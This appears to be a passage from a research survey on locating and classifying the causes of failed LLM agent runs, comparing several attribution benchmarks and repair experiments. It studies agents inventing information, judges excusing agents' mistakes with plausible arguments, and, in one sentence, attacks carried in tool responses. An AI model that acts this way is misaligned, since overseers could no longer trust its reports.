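Three of the seven models had both kinds of information when they made their suggestions for the annotators. GPT-5.4's suggestions matched the final label in 55.8% of coding runs, compared with 10.5% when it acted as a plain judge. The figures were 48.8% and 17.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 31.4% and 17.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The annotators had seen the suggestions and may have followed them, which would have raised these match rates. Still, the differences suggest that the models might find more with a full record than they did as plain judges.

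### How TrajDebug handles many mistakes in one run

Long runs also contain more mistakes to choose from. In 50 failed runs from Who&When and AgentDebugBench, Qi and colleagues' annotators found 381 mistakes, an average of 7.6 per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the mistakes other than each run's gold step, and another 7% had no effect on later steps. These percentages are rough because the annotators often disagreed about the outcomes (kappa 0.38).

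TrajDebug tries to separate the mistakes that mattered from the others. It first summarizes each step at three levels of detail, so that the judge can read the current step closely and the distant ones in outline. The judge then looks for mistakes step by step and, for each one, must quote both the wrong statement and the text it contradicts. Next, TrajDebug groups repeated versions of the same mistake and determines whether the agent repaired it and whether it affected the outcome. A final model call chooses among the mistakes that still look relevant.

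In one airline run of 49 steps, a customer asks to upgrade only the outbound flight. The agent agrees at step 25, although the airline's policy requires the same cabin class for every flight in a booking. The payment then fails repeatedly, and the agent tries other ways to pay before handing the customer to a human. TrajDebug identified nine mistakes, kept four as relevant and chose step 25 as the cause, as the annotators had. The failed payments were easier to notice, but they resulted from the upgrade that the policy didn't allow.

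TrajDebug, which uses the open model Qwen3-235B, raised step accuracy from 42.8% to 52.8% on customer service and from 17.4% to 24.4% on coding, compared with using the same model as a plain judge. The coding gain amounts to six runs. On customer service, a stronger model used as a plain judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did almost as well, finding the correct step in 210 of the 400 runs, one fewer than TrajDebug.

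When Qi and colleagues replaced TrajDebug's summaries with the truncated text given to the plain judges, its accuracy fell to 20.0% on customer service and 15.1% on coding, the largest loss from removing any part of the method. The runs, labels and model stayed the same, so the drop suggests that access to distant parts of the record matters.

### RootSE and the noise in coding runs

Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) introduce RootSE in *TrajAudit*. It is a benchmark of 102 failed runs by single coding agents, averaging 51.7 steps. They began with 500 runs and removed those with unclear tasks or tests that checked unstated requirements. They then kept only runs that failed exactly one test, because several failures in one run might have had separate causes. The remaining runs are easier to label than a typical failed coding run, and two annotators reached a kappa of 0.78 on them before discussion.

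Wang and colleagues also checked some labels by re-running. In 30 randomly chosen runs, the annotators replaced the gold step with a corrected one, without consulting the reference patch (a known working change to the code), and let the agent finish. All 30 runs then succeeded, which is unlikely to happen by chance alone and supports the claim that correcting these steps is enough to rescue the runs. It does not show that each is the *earliest* such step, because the annotators did not correct the steps before it.

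The main judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which saw the test code and error messages as well as the run. Without the reference patch, it found the gold step in 24.5% of runs with the all-at-once method, 22.6% with step-by-step and 11.8% with binary search. Adding the patch raised these figures by 1 to 7 percentage points. Only three runs were too long for the all-at-once judge to read in full, so context overflow explains little of the inaccuracy.

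Wang and colleagues suspected that irrelevant text was a bigger problem. Tool results, such as file listings and code, make up about three quarters of the text in these runs. Their method, TrajAudit, hides a step's tool result unless it contains a code change or a word such as "error". The judge starts with a provisional diagnosis based on the failed test, then opens hidden results as needed. TrajAudit hid the results of 94.6% of steps, and the judge opened about a fifth of those.

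With TrajAudit, the same model found 52.0% of gold steps. Showing all the tool results from the start reduced this to 38.2%, and leaving out the provisional diagnosis reduced it to 34.3%. TraceElephant's judge did better with more of the record, whereas TrajAudit's did better when most of the record was initially hidden. The two results are compatible because TrajAudit's judge could still retrieve the hidden parts. Accuracy depends on both what a judge can look up and how much it has to read before it knows what to look for.

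Early mistakes were still hard to locate. When the gold step was in the first fifth of a run, TrajAudit found it 19–26% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 54–57% for gold steps near the middle. TraceElephant has a similar pattern for Magentic-One, where the judge found 8% of the earliest third of gold steps and 52% of the latest third. Wang and colleagues explain that when a run follows a bad plan from the start, there is no visible point where it goes wrong.

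Of TrajAudit's wrong answers, 81% named a step after the gold one, by an average of 14.5 steps. This is partly because an early gold step has more steps after it than before it. But it also fits the explanation that judges pick the step where a mistake becomes visible.

### Length and domain

The experiments that remove information from a judge keep the runs and labels fixed, but none of these benchmarks varies only length or only domain. A controlled test of length might add harmless steps to a run without changing the gold step or its consequences.

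Researchers also count steps differently. Runs in Who&When average 22.2 steps if each log entry counts as a step, but 15.7 if only calls to a language model count, as in Chen and colleagues' work. Wang and colleagues report an average of 5.2, which looks wrong because the shortest runs have five steps. Dividing a run into smaller steps also gives the judge more steps to choose from when locating the same failure.

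In Qi and colleagues' results, accuracy is generally lower on longer runs, but the customer-service runs are a large exception. They are more than three times as long as Who&When's generated runs, yet six of the seven plain judges did better on them. The GAIA runs in AgentDebugBench are about as long as the customer-service runs, but every plain judge scored 9 to 22 points lower on the GAIA runs. Something other than length must account for that gap, possibly the kind of task, the way the agents failed or the quality of the labels.

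RootSE allows a comparison of coding runs by length. TrajAudit found 46.7% of gold steps in runs of 53 to 70 steps and 55.0% in longer ones, while the best competing method's accuracy rose from 30.0% to 35.0%. The groups are small, but these results don't suggest that accuracy keeps falling as coding runs get longer.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of long runs, with 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps, from travel planning, web tasks, coding and other work. The researchers tested five existing methods on these runs and on Who&When, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for all of them. Step accuracy was 30.4–36.4% on Who&When and 2.8–13.2% on the longer runs. They warn that the gap cannot be attributed to length alone, because the domains and how the agents work also differ. Stronger models did not close the gap; GPT-5.6 Sol reached 17.0% on a sample of 200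 runs with the all-at-once procedure.

Human labels were also less certain on these runs, and two annotators chose exactly the same step in only 40.3% of comparisons. Zhang, Feng and colleagues sorted the runs by length into five groups. Every method was most accurate on the shortest group, but accuracy did not fall steadily after that. The accuracy of their own method rose from 18.6% on the second-longest group to 23.6% on the longest. The groups contain different mixtures of tasks, which could hide or create a decline in accuracy as runs get longer.

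Comparing runs from the same source removes some of that problem. On two of the five sources (a travel-planning benchmark and a set of everyday service tasks), all six methods were less accurate on the runs with the most text than on those with the least. The methods did not all show this drop on the other three sources, and accuracy did not consistently fall as more steps followed the gold step. Longer records probably make the task harder in some domains, but long runs also tend to contain more complicated failures, and these benchmarks don't separate that effect from the difficulty of reading more text.

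## Naming the kind of cause: agent error, tool fault or faulty task

A judge that names the right step may still be wrong about what happened there. In the invented run about company revenue, the Reader reports 640 million for 2024 at step 4. With small changes to the run, the same team could fail for quite different reasons:

| The tool returned | The Reader wrote | Cause of the failure | What needs repair |
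|---|---|---|---|
| 460 million | 640 million | The agent misread a correct result | The Reader |
| 640 million, because the software that extracts text from the report swapped two digits | 640 million | The tool was faulty | The text extraction |
| 460 million | 460 million | The team correctly answered 15%, but the benchmark's reference answer was wrong | The task |

A judge needs the tool's raw output to tell an agent error from a tool fault, but Who&When's logs mostly omit it. If the task's reference answer is wrong, no step caused the failure, and a judge that must name one will point the developer to a step that doesn't need fixing.

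### TRAIL: listing every error

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) asks the judge to list every error in a run, with its location and category. Most of the 148 runs come from a team of agents answering GAIA questions, and the rest come from a single agent fixing software bugs from SWE-Bench Lite. Four annotators marked 841 errors, an average of between five and six per run, which is a reason to object to benchmarks that allow only one cause.

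The roughly 20 categories cover reasoning, planning and system execution. Reasoning errors include invented facts, misread tool results and badly formatted output. Planning errors include forgetting earlier instructions and drifting from the goal. Execution errors are mostly faults outside the model, such as a missing access key or a service that is down. Such faults are rare in the data, whereas formatting errors and ignored instructions make up 353 of the 841 errors. The overall scores are therefore a poor measure of whether a judge can recognize a faulty tool.

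In the table, the category score is an F1 score, which falls when the judge misses errors or reports errors that aren't there. The location score measures whether the judge found the right places, and the last score requires both the right place and the right category. All scores are multiplied by 100, and a dash means the runs exceeded the model's input limit.

| Judge | GAIA: category | GAIA: location | GAIA: both | Bug fixing: category | Bug fixing: location | Bug fixing: both |
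|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9 | 54.6 | 18.3 | 14.8 | 23.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.7 | 37.2 | 10.0 | 21.3 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| o3 | 29.6 | 53.5 | 9.2 | – | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.4 | 20.4 | 4.7 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.8 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| o1 | 13.8 | 4.0 | 1.3 | – | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 19.1 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

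Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were almost equally good at locating errors in the GAIA runs. Both lost most of that score when they also had to name the error's category, but Gemini's combined score was twice o3's. The paper's headline figure of 11% for Gemini is roughly the average of its combined scores on the two sets of runs. The GAIA set has nearly four times as many runs as the other, so counting every run equally would give about 16%.

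More reasoning helped o3 locate errors much more than it helped o3 categorize them. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, its location score on GAIA rose from 33.1 to 53.5, while its category score rose only from 26.4 to 29.6. Deshpande and colleagues write that the location, category and combined scores all fall as reasoning effort falls, but the combined score was highest at the medium setting.

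Scores varied widely by category: Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67 on misread tool results, while nearly every model scored zero on failures to keep track of context. Some of the inaccuracy may also come from the labels. Reviewers who rechecked 63 runs changed the labels on 5–6% of the logged operations, which Deshpande and colleagues take as a sign of high agreement. But the reviewers started from a colleague's labels, and only 29% of all operations contain an error, so people may disagree considerably more often about the operations that do.

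These models date from 2025 or earlier. *VerifyMAS* (2026) tests a newer method on TRAIL but uses different measures, so its scores aren't directly comparable. The method reaches an F1 of 24.9 for the type of error and 7.6 for the agent and the type together. On Aegis-Bench, another benchmark, it scored much higher when the researchers merged the fine categories into three broad ones. They conclude that it confuses related subtypes more often than it misses the general source of a failure. That is probably part of the explanation, but a judge is also more likely to pick the right category by chance when there are only three.

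Judges can do well when the question is narrow enough. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) examines failures caused by skills, which are packaged instructions that a developer adds to an agent. Its method, SkillTriage, takes a majority vote over three attempts. It matched a human audit on the broad category in 117 of 125 failures and on the exact subcategory in 111. However, SkillTriage only had to work out how a skill caused the failure, and always choosing the most common broad category would be right in at least 86 of the 125 cases (69%).

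### AgentRx: checking the run before judging it

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) returns to naming one cause per run. Its original benchmark has 115 failed runs: 29 by a customer-service agent from τ-bench, 42 by Flash (a system that diagnoses cloud-service incidents) and 44 Magentic-One runs from Who&When. The gold step is the first failure from which the agents did not recover, and annotators gave it one of nine categories. The counts below are calculated from the paper's published percentages.

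| Category | Meaning | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of tool output | The agent drew a wrong conclusion from a result | 36 |
| Plan adherence failure | It skipped required steps or added unplanned ones | 21 |
| Under-specified user intent | Information needed for the task was missing | 16 |
| Intent–plan misalignment | It misunderstood the goal or its limits | 11 |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety filter or access restriction blocked it | 9 |
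| Invention of new information | It made up, altered or left out information | 8 |
| System failure | A tool or service could not be reached | 8 |
| Intent not supported | No available tool could do what the user asked | 5 |
| Invalid invocation | It called a tool with missing or malformed input | 1 |

In about a third of the runs (38), the labeled cause is mainly outside the agent: missing information, a block, an outage or a missing tool. The distinction between agent error and outside causes is not always clear. In one τ-bench run, the task required a black lamp but didn't specify which of several the customer wanted. The annotators attributed this failure to the user, but the category they used also covers an agent that should have asked for clarification and didn't.

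Before the judge gives its verdict, AgentRx generates a set of checks, called *constraints*. It writes general constraints once, from the descriptions of the tools and the rules of the domain. At each step it adds constraints based on the task and the run so far. A constraint C has a guard G, which determines whether it applies at step k, and an assertion to test:

result of C at step k = skipped, if G(k) = 0

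result of C at step k = satisfied or violated, if G(k) = 1

Ordinary code tests assertions about structured data, such as whether two numbers match. A language model tests assertions that require interpretation, such as whether a customer agreed to a refund. AgentRx records every violation with its evidence. The judge then receives the run, the list of violations and a checklist of yes/no questions about each category.

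In the invented run, a constraint might require every figure the Reader reports to match the page it opened. At step 3 the page and the Reader both give 400 million, which satisfies the constraint. At step 4 the page gives 460 million but the Reader reports 640 million, so AgentRx records a violation with both figures. At step 5 the Analyst reads no page, so the guard skips the check. A similar constraint would flag the harmless slip about June at step 2, so the judge still has to decide which violation explains the failure.

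The next questions on the checklist are whether the agent had received a relevant tool result, drew a conclusion from it and contradicted it. All three answers are yes, which points to a misread result. But the agent also relied on the figure of 640 million, which appears nowhere in the evidence, so the run meets the test for invented information. A judge could therefore understand the failure perfectly and still choose a different category from the annotators.

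Barke and colleagues give a real case of the same kind. A shop's agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, although the tool's correct response contained a different number. AgentRx wrote a constraint that counted the options in the response and compared the total with the agent's figure.

This check assumes the tool's response is correct. If the text extraction had returned 640 million in the invented run, the Reader's figure would have matched it and satisfied the constraint. The category "system failure" wouldn't help much either, since it covers tools that can't be reached rather than tools that return wrong data without an error.

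### How much the checks help

Barke and colleagues report gains of 23.6 percentage points in finding the step and 22.9 in naming the cause. Microsoft Research's March 2026 post *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes these as gains over prompting baselines. A later version of the paper extends the benchmark to 170 runs, including a fourth group called RelWork, and allows a stricter comparison. The table shows percent accuracy for GPT-5 as a plain judge and for GPT-5 with both the violations and the checklist.

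| Runs | Step: plain | Step: with checks | Category: plain | Category: with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 29.9 | 39.3 | 30.8 | 47.0 |
| Flash | 80.2 | 80.2 | 58.7 | 59.5 |
| Magentic-One | 32.6 | 35.6 | 35.6 | 42.4 |
| RelWork | 51.9 | 61.5 | 46.7 | 59.3 |

The checks clearly help on τ-bench and RelWork and make almost no difference on Flash. Barke and colleagues' summary uses the best of several variants for each group of runs, which makes the gains look larger. Its 82.5% step accuracy on Flash comes from a variant that uses the checklist without the violations. Even with the best variants, no group gains more than 12.8 points in step accuracy or 16.2 in category accuracy over the plain judge.

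AgentRx's gain is larger against a different baseline. On τ-bench, the Who&When procedure, with its prompt adapted to ask for the first unrecoverable failure, found the right step 18.8% of the time, compared with 42.7% for the best AgentRx variant. The plain judge already beats the Who&When procedure by 11 points of that 24-point gap.

The Flash results show most clearly that finding the step and naming the cause are separate skills. The plain judge found the right step in 80% of its answers but named the correct category in only 58.7%, so at least 21% of its answers had the right step and the wrong category. The 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because the runs have a median of only three steps. On Magentic-One, the plain judge named the category slightly more often than it found the step, but its category score of 35.6% was only slightly above the 34% it would have scored by always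 answering "misread tool output".

The benefit also depends on the model. When DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the constraints and judged the runs, the violations raised category accuracy by 6 to 9 points on τ-bench and Flash but had no consistent effect on the other two groups. With GPT-5, even the cheaper way of generating constraints raises the cost from about 5 to 18 cents per run.

### When the task is at fault

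*Verifying the Verifiers*, a 2026 workshop paper by Hu, Shukla and Huang, examines whether a coding agent's failures come from its own errors or from defective tasks. A defective task may have an ambiguous description, tests that pass and fail unpredictably, or a broken environment. If developers use failures on such tasks as training signals, they penalize the agent for errors it didn't make.

Their system, AutoTriage, uses a judge that can investigate the failure. They tested three models with three levels of access: only the text of the run, permission to read files, and a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the environment in which the judge can run code and tests. They measured agreement with kappa, which is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance.

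*Verifying the Verifiers* reports that the best of the nine combinations, GPT-5.2 Codex with the sandbox, reached a kappa of 0.833, compared with 0.929 between human annotators. If agent errors and task defects were equally common, these values would correspond to agreement in about 92% and 96% of cases. Choosing the best of nine results probably makes the judge look slightly better than it is. Sandbox access did not help every model equally, so a judge must also be able to choose what to test and interpret the result.

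Defective tasks are common enough to affect how failures are classified. *Veritas* (2026) audited the programs that mark agents' work in several benchmarks. In Agents' Last Exam, it confirmed that the official checkers for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. Most of the defects made the checkers too lenient, which hides failures, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents are wrongly blamed. That happens when a checker is too strict and fails a run in which the agent did nothing wrong.

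Some runs fail before the agent has had a fair attempt. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), which tests agents in several languages, 8.5% of runs ended without a gradable result, and a naive count would have recorded them as agent errors. The researchers rule out these breakdowns before blaming the agent. They also compare each failure with a successful run of the same task in English, which gives the judge evidence that the failed run alone does not contain. If the agent took the same correct action in both runs and the checker rejected only one, the checker is at fault.

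### Which way judges err

Hu and colleagues found that weaker judges too often blamed the task for the agent's errors, defending what the agent had done with plausible arguments. This mistake is easy to make because most task descriptions leave something unsaid, so a judge looking for an ambiguity will usually find one. If developers then discard the supposedly faulty tasks, they lose examples of real mistakes from which the agent could have learned.

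The AgentRx results include errors in the opposite direction. On τ-bench, GPT-5 with the checklist alone used "plan adherence failure" as a catch-all, a label that attributes the failure to the agent. It never correctly identified an under-specified request or a request that no tool could fulfil, and adding the violations did not change this. The violations helped it recognize a system failure in two of three attempts, but all three attempts were on the same run.

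In one Flash run, a database query failed because the service could not be reached, but most of the checks concerned how the agent had written the query, which led the judge towards blaming the agent. The opposite happened in a Magentic-One run. The Orchestrator wrongly assumed that a PDF had been downloaded and built its plan on that assumption, but AgentRx blamed a safety filter that blocked a request much later, at step 51.

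Judges are therefore not consistently too harsh or too lenient towards agents. Their bias may depend on the kind of task and on the verdicts the prompt lets them choose from. Hu and colleagues make a defective task one of the main possible verdicts, whereas five of AgentRx's nine categories describe mistakes by the agent. To correct for a judge's bias, a developer would need to measure it on labelled failures from the same system, with the same prompt.

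A judge that excuses another agent's mistake is also not necessarily excusing itself. Hu and colleagues reasonably warn that the bias they found could affect agents that learn from their own criticism, but an agent reviewing its own work may also have the separate problem of not noticing its errors. One could test for self-excuse by showing a judge the same failed run twice, described once as its own work and once as another agent's, and comparing the verdicts.

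## Experiments that plant an error or re-run the agent

An expert who names the decisive step in a log gives an opinion about what would have happened if that step had gone differently. Researchers can also test this by experiment. They can plant an error in a run that would have succeeded and check that it now fails, or they can correct a step in a failed run and let the agents continue to see whether they now succeed. The second experiment, *counterfactual replay*, applies the counterfactual definition directly.

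### Planting one error in a successful run

Suppose that on another attempt at the company revenue task, the Reader copies both figures correctly and the team answers 15%. An experimenter replays steps 1 to 3 as recorded, changes the Reader's figure at step 4 from 460 to 640 million, and lets the agents continue. If the Checker opens the report and catches the error, the run still succeeds and the experimenter discards it. If the team answers 60%, the experimenter adds the run to the benchmark with the Reader at step 4 as the gold answer.

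In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) used this procedure to make 12,326 failed runs, 67 times as many as Who&When has, from 26 benchmarks. The runs cover nine kinds of task and 15 agent frameworks, according to *ReCast* (2026), which uses them to train and test an attribution method. They contain 18 kinds of planted error, from misperceiving an input to poor coordination, and the answer key gives each error's kind, agent and step. About half of the runs (6,257) contain only text, and the others involve images or video.

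Replaying the opening steps exactly helps keep the label correct. If the agents generated those steps again, they might make their own mistake before the planted one, and the label would then be on the wrong step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) explain in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that Who&When Pro replays stored tool results and aborts if the replay raises an error.

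Keeping only the runs that fail does not ensure that the planted error caused the failure, because agents sometimes fail by chance. Suppose the agents would finish correctly from step 4 in 80% of continuations. If the experimenter planted a harmless remark there, 20% of the runs would still fail, and the experimenter would keep those runs and label the remark as the cause. If half of all planted errors were harmless and the other half always caused failure, one in six of the retained runs would have a wrong label. Re-running the agent several times from the same point, with and without the planted error, would expose most of these cases.

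### How Aegis, TracerTraj and AFTraj get their labels

In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove chance from the agents' behaviour by running every agent on GPT-4o-mini with a fixed random seed and at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. They first collected successful runs from six multi-agent frameworks on mathematics, coding, science and general questions. They then gave a second model a plan naming one or more agents and the kinds of error each should make. This model either altered what an agent read or replaced what the agent wrote. If the run failed, the researchers used the plan as its label. This produced 9,533 runs with 14 kinds of error, taken from a taxonomy that other researchers had derived from more than 150 natural failures.

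The labels list agents and kinds of error but not steps, so they can't be used to measure step-level accuracy. They also record what the manipulator intended, which may differ from what caused the failure. If a plan targets two agents and one error would have been enough to cause the failure, the labels still list both agents as responsible.

Aegis regenerates the whole run instead of replaying the opening steps. Liu and colleagues object that the new run can then drift from the original before the planted error, although Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Liu's team does not report how often this happens. Setting the temperature to 0 does not fully prevent drift. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, explains that the output of hosted models can still vary because of rounding and because the provider processes requests in batches of different sizes.

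*AgenTracer* (2025) combines planted errors with corrections to failed runs. Its dataset, TracerTraj, has more than 2,000 failed runs from six sources and is mainly for training a small judge, AgenTracer-8B. To label a failed run, the method replaces the agents' actions with "oracle guidance", a source of correct actions, and looks for the decisive step. The errors in runs labeled this way occurred naturally, and only the labels come from an experiment.

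However, the guidance must correct only that step. In the invented run, someone could replace the slip about June at step 2 with a note that the 2024 revenue was 460 million. The run would probably succeed, even though step 2 did not contribute to the failure.

*AgentForesight* (2026), which introduced AFTraj, plants errors at randomly chosen steps. For runs that use tools, it re-runs the system after the planted error so that later agents can react to it. For short mathematics and coding runs, it only rewrites the text of the chosen turn. In the invented run, such a rewrite could leave the Reader reporting 640 million while the Analyst still calculated with 460 million. A judge could find the planted error from that mismatch, which a natural run would not contain.

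### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Planting an error requires a successful run, so these benchmarks leave out tasks that the agents never solve. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each and failed every attempt on 28 of them. Failures on such tasks may look quite different from a single error in an otherwise correct run.

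Natural errors can also be inconspicuous. Shen and colleagues found that in 81% of the failed coding runs they measured, the chance of success fell most at a step where the agent was only reading something. Half of these steps came in the first 28% of the run, whereas AgentForesight plants errors evenly along the part of the run that the agents control. A manipulator that must produce a recognizable kind of error may also write a more obvious error than a misunderstanding that begins while an agent is reading a file.

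The designers also decide how common each kind of error is. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from ActBench, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Responses from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the attack that way, so the high share doesn't show that agents are particularly vulnerable to those responses. An average score on planted errors likewise depends partly on which errors the designers chose to plant.

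None of this proves that planted errors are easier to locate. Discarding runs that still succeed removes the errors that agents noticed, which are probably the most obvious ones. A fair comparison would test one judge on natural and planted failures from the same agents, on similar tasks and in runs of similar length.

### DoVer: correcting a suspect step

DoVer, a debugging method by Ma and colleagues, starts from natural failures. The published Who&When logs don't contain enough information to resume a run, so the researchers ran Magentic-One again on the same questions and saved its state at every step. When a run fails, GPT-4o splits it into separate attempts, starting a new one wherever the Orchestrator makes a new plan. For each attempt, GPT-4o names a suspect step and writes a correction to the Orchestrator's plan or instructions. The system then resumes the run from that step with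 the correction applied, three times per correction.

The table shows the results, including those for a second team of agents that solves math problems (GSMPlus). A hypothesis counts as supported if at least two of the three continuations succeed. It counts as refuted if fewer than two succeed and the agents carry out the correction but make little progress in at least two of the three.

| Questions | Tasks | Failed at first | Corrections tested | Continuations that succeeded (%) | Supported (%) | Refuted (%) |
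|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 28 | 26 | 72 | 17.6 | 15.3 | 13.9 |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 29 | 26 | 99 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 21.2 |
| GAIA, other easy questions | 45 | 26 | 63 | 27.5 | 34.9 | 23.8 |
| GSMPlus | 2,400 | 214 | 198 | 49.0 | – | – |

In one refuted case, GPT-4o blamed the WebSurfer agent for not finding a data file that the agent had already opened. The WebSurfer followed the corrected instruction to open the file, and the run failed again.

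On the first two sets of questions, most of the hypotheses were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't follow the correction. In one case, the correction required the WebSurfer to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. After Ma and colleagues gave the WebSurfer a scroll-to-bottom tool and improved its handling of PDFs, DoVer solved three tasks that had been inconclusive.

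A step may still have contributed to the failure even if correcting it doesn't fix the final answer. For example, if the Reader had misread both revenue figures, correcting only one would leave the answer wrong, although that correction was necessary.

The success rates are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the agents would have succeeded on a second try. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods in which the model criticizes its final answer and then revises it or continues. Neither method solved any of the 26 failed GAIA tasks from Who&When. But both start at the end of the run, while DoVer goes back to an earlier step, and going back could help even if the diagnosis is wrong.

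Success rates on the first attempts give a rough idea of how much luck matters. Magentic-One initially solved only two of the 28 AssistantBench tasks and three of the 29 GAIA tasks from Who&When, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the 17.6% on those sets. It solved 19 of the 45 easier GAIA tasks, and the mathematics team solved 91% of its problems. The tasks that failed are presumably harder than average, but simply retrying might still have solved many of them. If each retry had a 30% chance of success, about 22% of hypotheses would count as supported by chance alone.

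### A rescue rate needs a control

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) points out that when an agent re-runs the whole task, it may succeed because the error was repaired or just by chance. To tell these apart, an experimenter can run two sets of continuations from the same restored state, changing the suspect step in one set and keeping the agent's original action in the other. In both sets, the agent is free to behave differently after that step.

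Here are made-up results for the failed revenue run, with 20 continuations in each condition:

| Step and change | Success with the change | Success with the original step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2: correct the remark about June | 14 of 20 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 0 points |
| Step 4: report 460 million | 18 of 20 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 70 points |
| Step 6: open the report and compare the figures | 18 of 20 (90%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 85 points |

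The correction at step 2 did nothing, even though 70% of the runs recovered after it. They recovered because going back to step 2 gave the Reader another chance to copy the 2024 revenue, and it usually copied the figure correctly. A developer who blamed step 2 and saw only the first column would wrongly think the diagnosis was right. At step 4, the misread figure stays in place in the control condition, so the team can recover only if a later agent notices it.

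Correcting either the Reader or the Checker rescues most runs, so the control does not settle which one to blame. By step 6 the team has fewer chances left to recover, so fewer of the unchanged runs succeed. This makes the difference larger at that step, but it does not make the Checker more responsible.

Trying several corrections and counting any success makes the problem worse. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) treats a step as responsible if at least one of K proposed replacements leads to success. With three proposals, each with a 70% chance of success whether or not the step mattered, the harmless slip at step 2 would count as responsible 97% of the time.

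With few continuations, a difference in success rates can also be due to chance. If all five continuations succeed with the change and one of five succeeds without it, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 2% of the time. If three of five succeed with the change and one of five without it, the probability is 26%.

### ReplayRCA: half of the failures rescued

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) made this control part of a benchmark's score. It simulates the back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. The simulation always responds to the same actions in the same way, so a program can restore any step exactly. Before each intervention, the program checks that every recorded observation reappears byte for byte.

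The judge reads a failed run, knows that it failed, and must name one step t and one replacement action a′. The original agent then continues five times after the replacement and five times after its own action a:

causal repair = success rate after a′ − success rate after a

The program removes free text, such as stated reasons, from the replacement before executing it. This prevents the judge from passing the solution to the agent in a note, which could happen with oracle guidance.

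The benchmark contains 62 failed runs by small models, averaging 66 steps. Canale and Soulis kept a run only if the agent repeated the failure in at least two of three fresh attempts. They also dropped a run if the agent succeeded in more than one of five continuations from its first irreversible action. The table shows seven of the 13 judges.

| Judge | Success after the change (%) | Causal repair (points) |
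|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.6 | 45.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 42.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.7 | 42.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.7 | 36.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.5 | 32.3 |
| Random step, original action | 27.7 | −0.6 |

Re-running the agent from a random step without changing anything succeeded 27.7% of the time. For the 13 judges, the two columns in the table differ by only 2 to 12 points, which implies a smaller correction than the 27.7 points that Canale and Soulis say the control removes from every score. The judges tended to choose late steps, where trying again rarely helped.

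In one 44-step run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed only because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine judges rewrote the email at step 43. All five continuations then succeeded for seven of these judges, and four of five succeeded for the other two, compared with one of five with the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42, and none of its continuations succeeded. With the original refund, three of five continuations succeeded because the agent got another chance to write the email.

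The experiment shows that current models can often turn a diagnosis into a useful correction. It does not show which model is best, since none of the 78 differences between pairs of judges is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, at which Claude Haiku 5.5's score rose from 32.3 to 47.4 points. The tasks are artificial, and Canale and Soulis excluded runs in which the agent ran out of steps, so the results may not apply to messier failures.

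Agreeing with other judges on the step also does not guarantee a good repair. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step in 87% of the failures, more often than any other judge, but came eighth in causal repair. Across all the judges, repair was 48.1 points when they chose the most popular step and 30.5 when they chose another, so a less popular step can still offer a workable repair.

Canale and Soulis also had some of the models supervise runs without knowing whether the runs would fail. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could let the agent proceed or replace the action, but it could make only one replacement per run. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 30.6 points on the 62 failures, compared with 45.2 when it diagnosed them afterwards. It often used its one replacement early to make the agent read something, but the agent could still make the same mistake later. The other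 three models that did both tasks showed no clear difference between them.

### Measuring when the agent lost its chance

ReplayRCA tests whether a better action would make the failed run succeed. Shah's Causal Agent Replay can also test what would happen if the agent made the same decision again. It keeps the steps before step k, has the same model choose step k again, and continues the run many times to estimate the chance of failure.

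Redoing step k also means redoing every step after it. In the example above, redoing step 2 gives a 70% chance of success only because the Reader gets another chance at step 4. Shah therefore takes the *latest* step that still makes a measurable difference when redone. The success rate is 70% after redoing step 4, 20% after redoing step 6, and 5% after redoing step 7. If 5% is too small to distinguish from zero, the answer is the Checker at step 6. With more continuations, 5% would become measurable and the answer would move to step 7. The earliest-decisive-error rule gives the Reader at step 4.

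For failures that need two mistakes, Shah divides the responsibility using *Shapley values*. These average how much each step adds to the chance of failure, over every order in which one could fix the steps at their recorded mistakes. Suppose a run fails only if the Reader misreads a figure and the Checker misses it, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when it tries again. The chance of failure is:

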